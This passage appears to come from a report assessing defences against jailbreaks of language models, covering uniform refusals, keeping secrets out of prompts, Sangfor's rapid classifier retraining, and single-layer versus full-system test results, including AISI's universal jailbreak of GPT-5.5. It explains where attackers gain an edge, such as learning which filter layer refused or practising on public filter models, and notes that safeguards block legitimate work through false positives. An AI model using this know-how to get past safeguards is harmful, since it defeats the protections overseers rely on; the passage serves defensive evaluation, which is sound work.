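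A filter that blocks any copied text could stop harmless replies that share a phrase with the instructions. Deep and colleagues report no false-positive rate, so the effect on legitimate users is unknown. They also recommend keeping secrets out of the prompt. This protects secrets better than any filter, because a model can't leak a password it never receives.

### Refusals that reveal less

If a refusal shows which layer blocked the request, the attacker can work on the layers one at a time. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend giving the same refusal whichever layer blocks the request.

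The evidence comes from a pipeline with an input filter, a model and an output filter. The best filter was Google's Gemma 2, a general-purpose model, given a short prompt with a few examples.

The attack succeeded 71% of the time when the attacker could see which layer acted, and 33% of the time when the attacker had no access to the target. The difference doesn't measure the benefit of hiding which layer acted, because the second attacker also couldn't practise on the target. Attackers of a public chatbot can usually send it as many prompts as their account allows, so making every layer's refusal look the same might still leave the success rate well above 33%. A proper comparison would test the same attacker on the same target twice, once with refusals that identify the layer and once without.

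The pipeline's settings also make the results hard to generalise. McKenzie and colleagues allowed a 15% false-positive rate, which should have made the attack harder but is far more than a commercial product could tolerate. On the other hand, their models were probably much smaller than those in commercial systems, and their filters were not trained the way the Constitutional Classifiers were.

Making refusals uniform is difficult. The proxy that Koutidis and colleagues tested refused blocked inputs many seconds faster than it answered other requests, so it would have to delay its quickest refusals to hide the difference. If a system shows replies as the model writes them, a reply that breaks off halfway also suggests that an output check stopped it.

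Secrecy also makes things harder for legitimate users, who can't tell what to change after a mistaken refusal. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI lets people who run into the model's safeguards retry the prompt on a less capable model. The option to retry is helpful, but it necessarily reveals to an attacker that a safeguard intervened.

McKenzie and colleagues also recommend that developers avoid using publicly available models as filters, a change that would not inconvenience users. An attacker with a copy of the filter can practise on it without sending the developer any requests.

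### Retraining on new misses

Developers can also try to close each gap quickly, accepting that attackers will get through. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor Technologies, a company in Shenzhen, does this for a guardrail it sells. The guardrail is a classifier with 1.7 billion parameters that labels each conversation harmful or harmless.

Staff confirm that a new kind of attack or harmful topic is getting past the classifier and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 similar texts, half of them harmful. The current classifier labels these texts, and the system keeps all those the classifier gets wrong or labels with low confidence, plus a sample of the rest. The system trains a new classifier on the texts kept from this round and every earlier one. The new version can go live if its F1 score is at least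 95 out of 100 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier threat.

A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for Sangfor's manual process. From April to June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language that has little training data and that the models writing the examples also handle badly.

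Ming and colleagues mostly report F1 scores but give recall and false-positive rates for two threats. The table compares the classifier that Sangfor released in March with the version trained on each threat.

| | Recall, March version | Recall, retrained | False-positive rate, March version | False-positive rate, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with gambling | 42.6% | 98.9% | 17.8% | 1.5% |
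| A new style of disguise | 97.4% | 97.7% | 66.9% | 1.7% |

Retraining more than doubled recall on the gambling requests but hardly changed it on the disguised prompts. The March version already caught nearly all the harmful disguised prompts, but only because it flagged most of the harmless ones too. "Closing" a threat can therefore mean catching more attacks or blocking fewer legitimate requests, and the F1 score doesn't show which.

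The classifier kept its general ability through retraining. Over six rounds, its score on six public benchmarks never ended more than 0.3 points below where it started. The new versions also had F1 scores of 92 to 97 on attacks that the researchers reproduced from published papers, so they had learned more than patterns specific to Sangfor's own traffic.

But training the classifier on one threat did little to improve its detection of the next. Its F1 score on the sixth threat rose from 58 to 69 over five rounds of training on the others, and reached 97 only after training on the sixth threat itself. An attacker with a new method therefore still has an advantage until somebody notices the method.

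The 16 to 24 hours also exclude the time before staff confirm the threat. One of Sangfor's detection methods automatically groups unusual conversations, but it alerts staff only once a group contains at least 30 conversations. By then, the guardrail may have missed dozens of attacks.

All these scores come from fixed test sets. Ming and colleagues report no attack adapted to an updated classifier, so the results show that Sangfor can quickly learn to recognise a known threat but don't show that attackers then need much longer to find another. The system also handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it doesn't cover attacks that build up over a conversation. Most of the evidence comes from Sangfor's own product and traffic, though the researchers have released nine of the test sets.

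### Results for one layer and for a full system

Results from AI companies often describe one layer, even when the product has several. The jailbreak test in the GPT-5.6 system card runs on the model without its production classifiers, and OpenAI says it "measures one layer of robustness". The refusal rates in OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra's safeguards also describe one layer, the model's training. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse about five times as many cyber jailbreaks as Astra. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show how many of the remaining jailbreaks the classifiers would stop.

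The opening summary of the GPT-5.6 card gives less precise evidence about the full system. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. Recall can't be calculated from this figure without the number of attacks that got through, and some of the additional blocked activity must be legitimate work, since OpenAI warns that the safeguards can get in the way of ordinary users. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. That measures effort, but to judge the safeguards a reader would also need to know how many jailbreaks the search found and how many still worked after the fixes.

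OpenAI reproduces each reported jailbreak, changes the safeguards and tests again. For Astra, it also reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing to check that the fixes still hold. These tests can catch old weaknesses that return, but like Sangfor's test sets, they cover only attacks that somebody has already found.

Outside testers have attacked complete products. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including tasks where the model acts over many steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The head of AISI's attack team said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the institute shares such findings with the companies, which try to fix the problem and report back. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times afterwards,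 but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

By contrast, FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, published in August 2026, reports no universal jailbreak for the same model, GPT-5.5, in any subject area tested, either by random search or with expert guidance. OpenAI's fixes may have worked, or FAR.AI's tools may have been weaker than AISI's experts, in which case a similar attack might still succeed. Repeating AISI's six-hour exercise on the updated system would help show which explanation is right.
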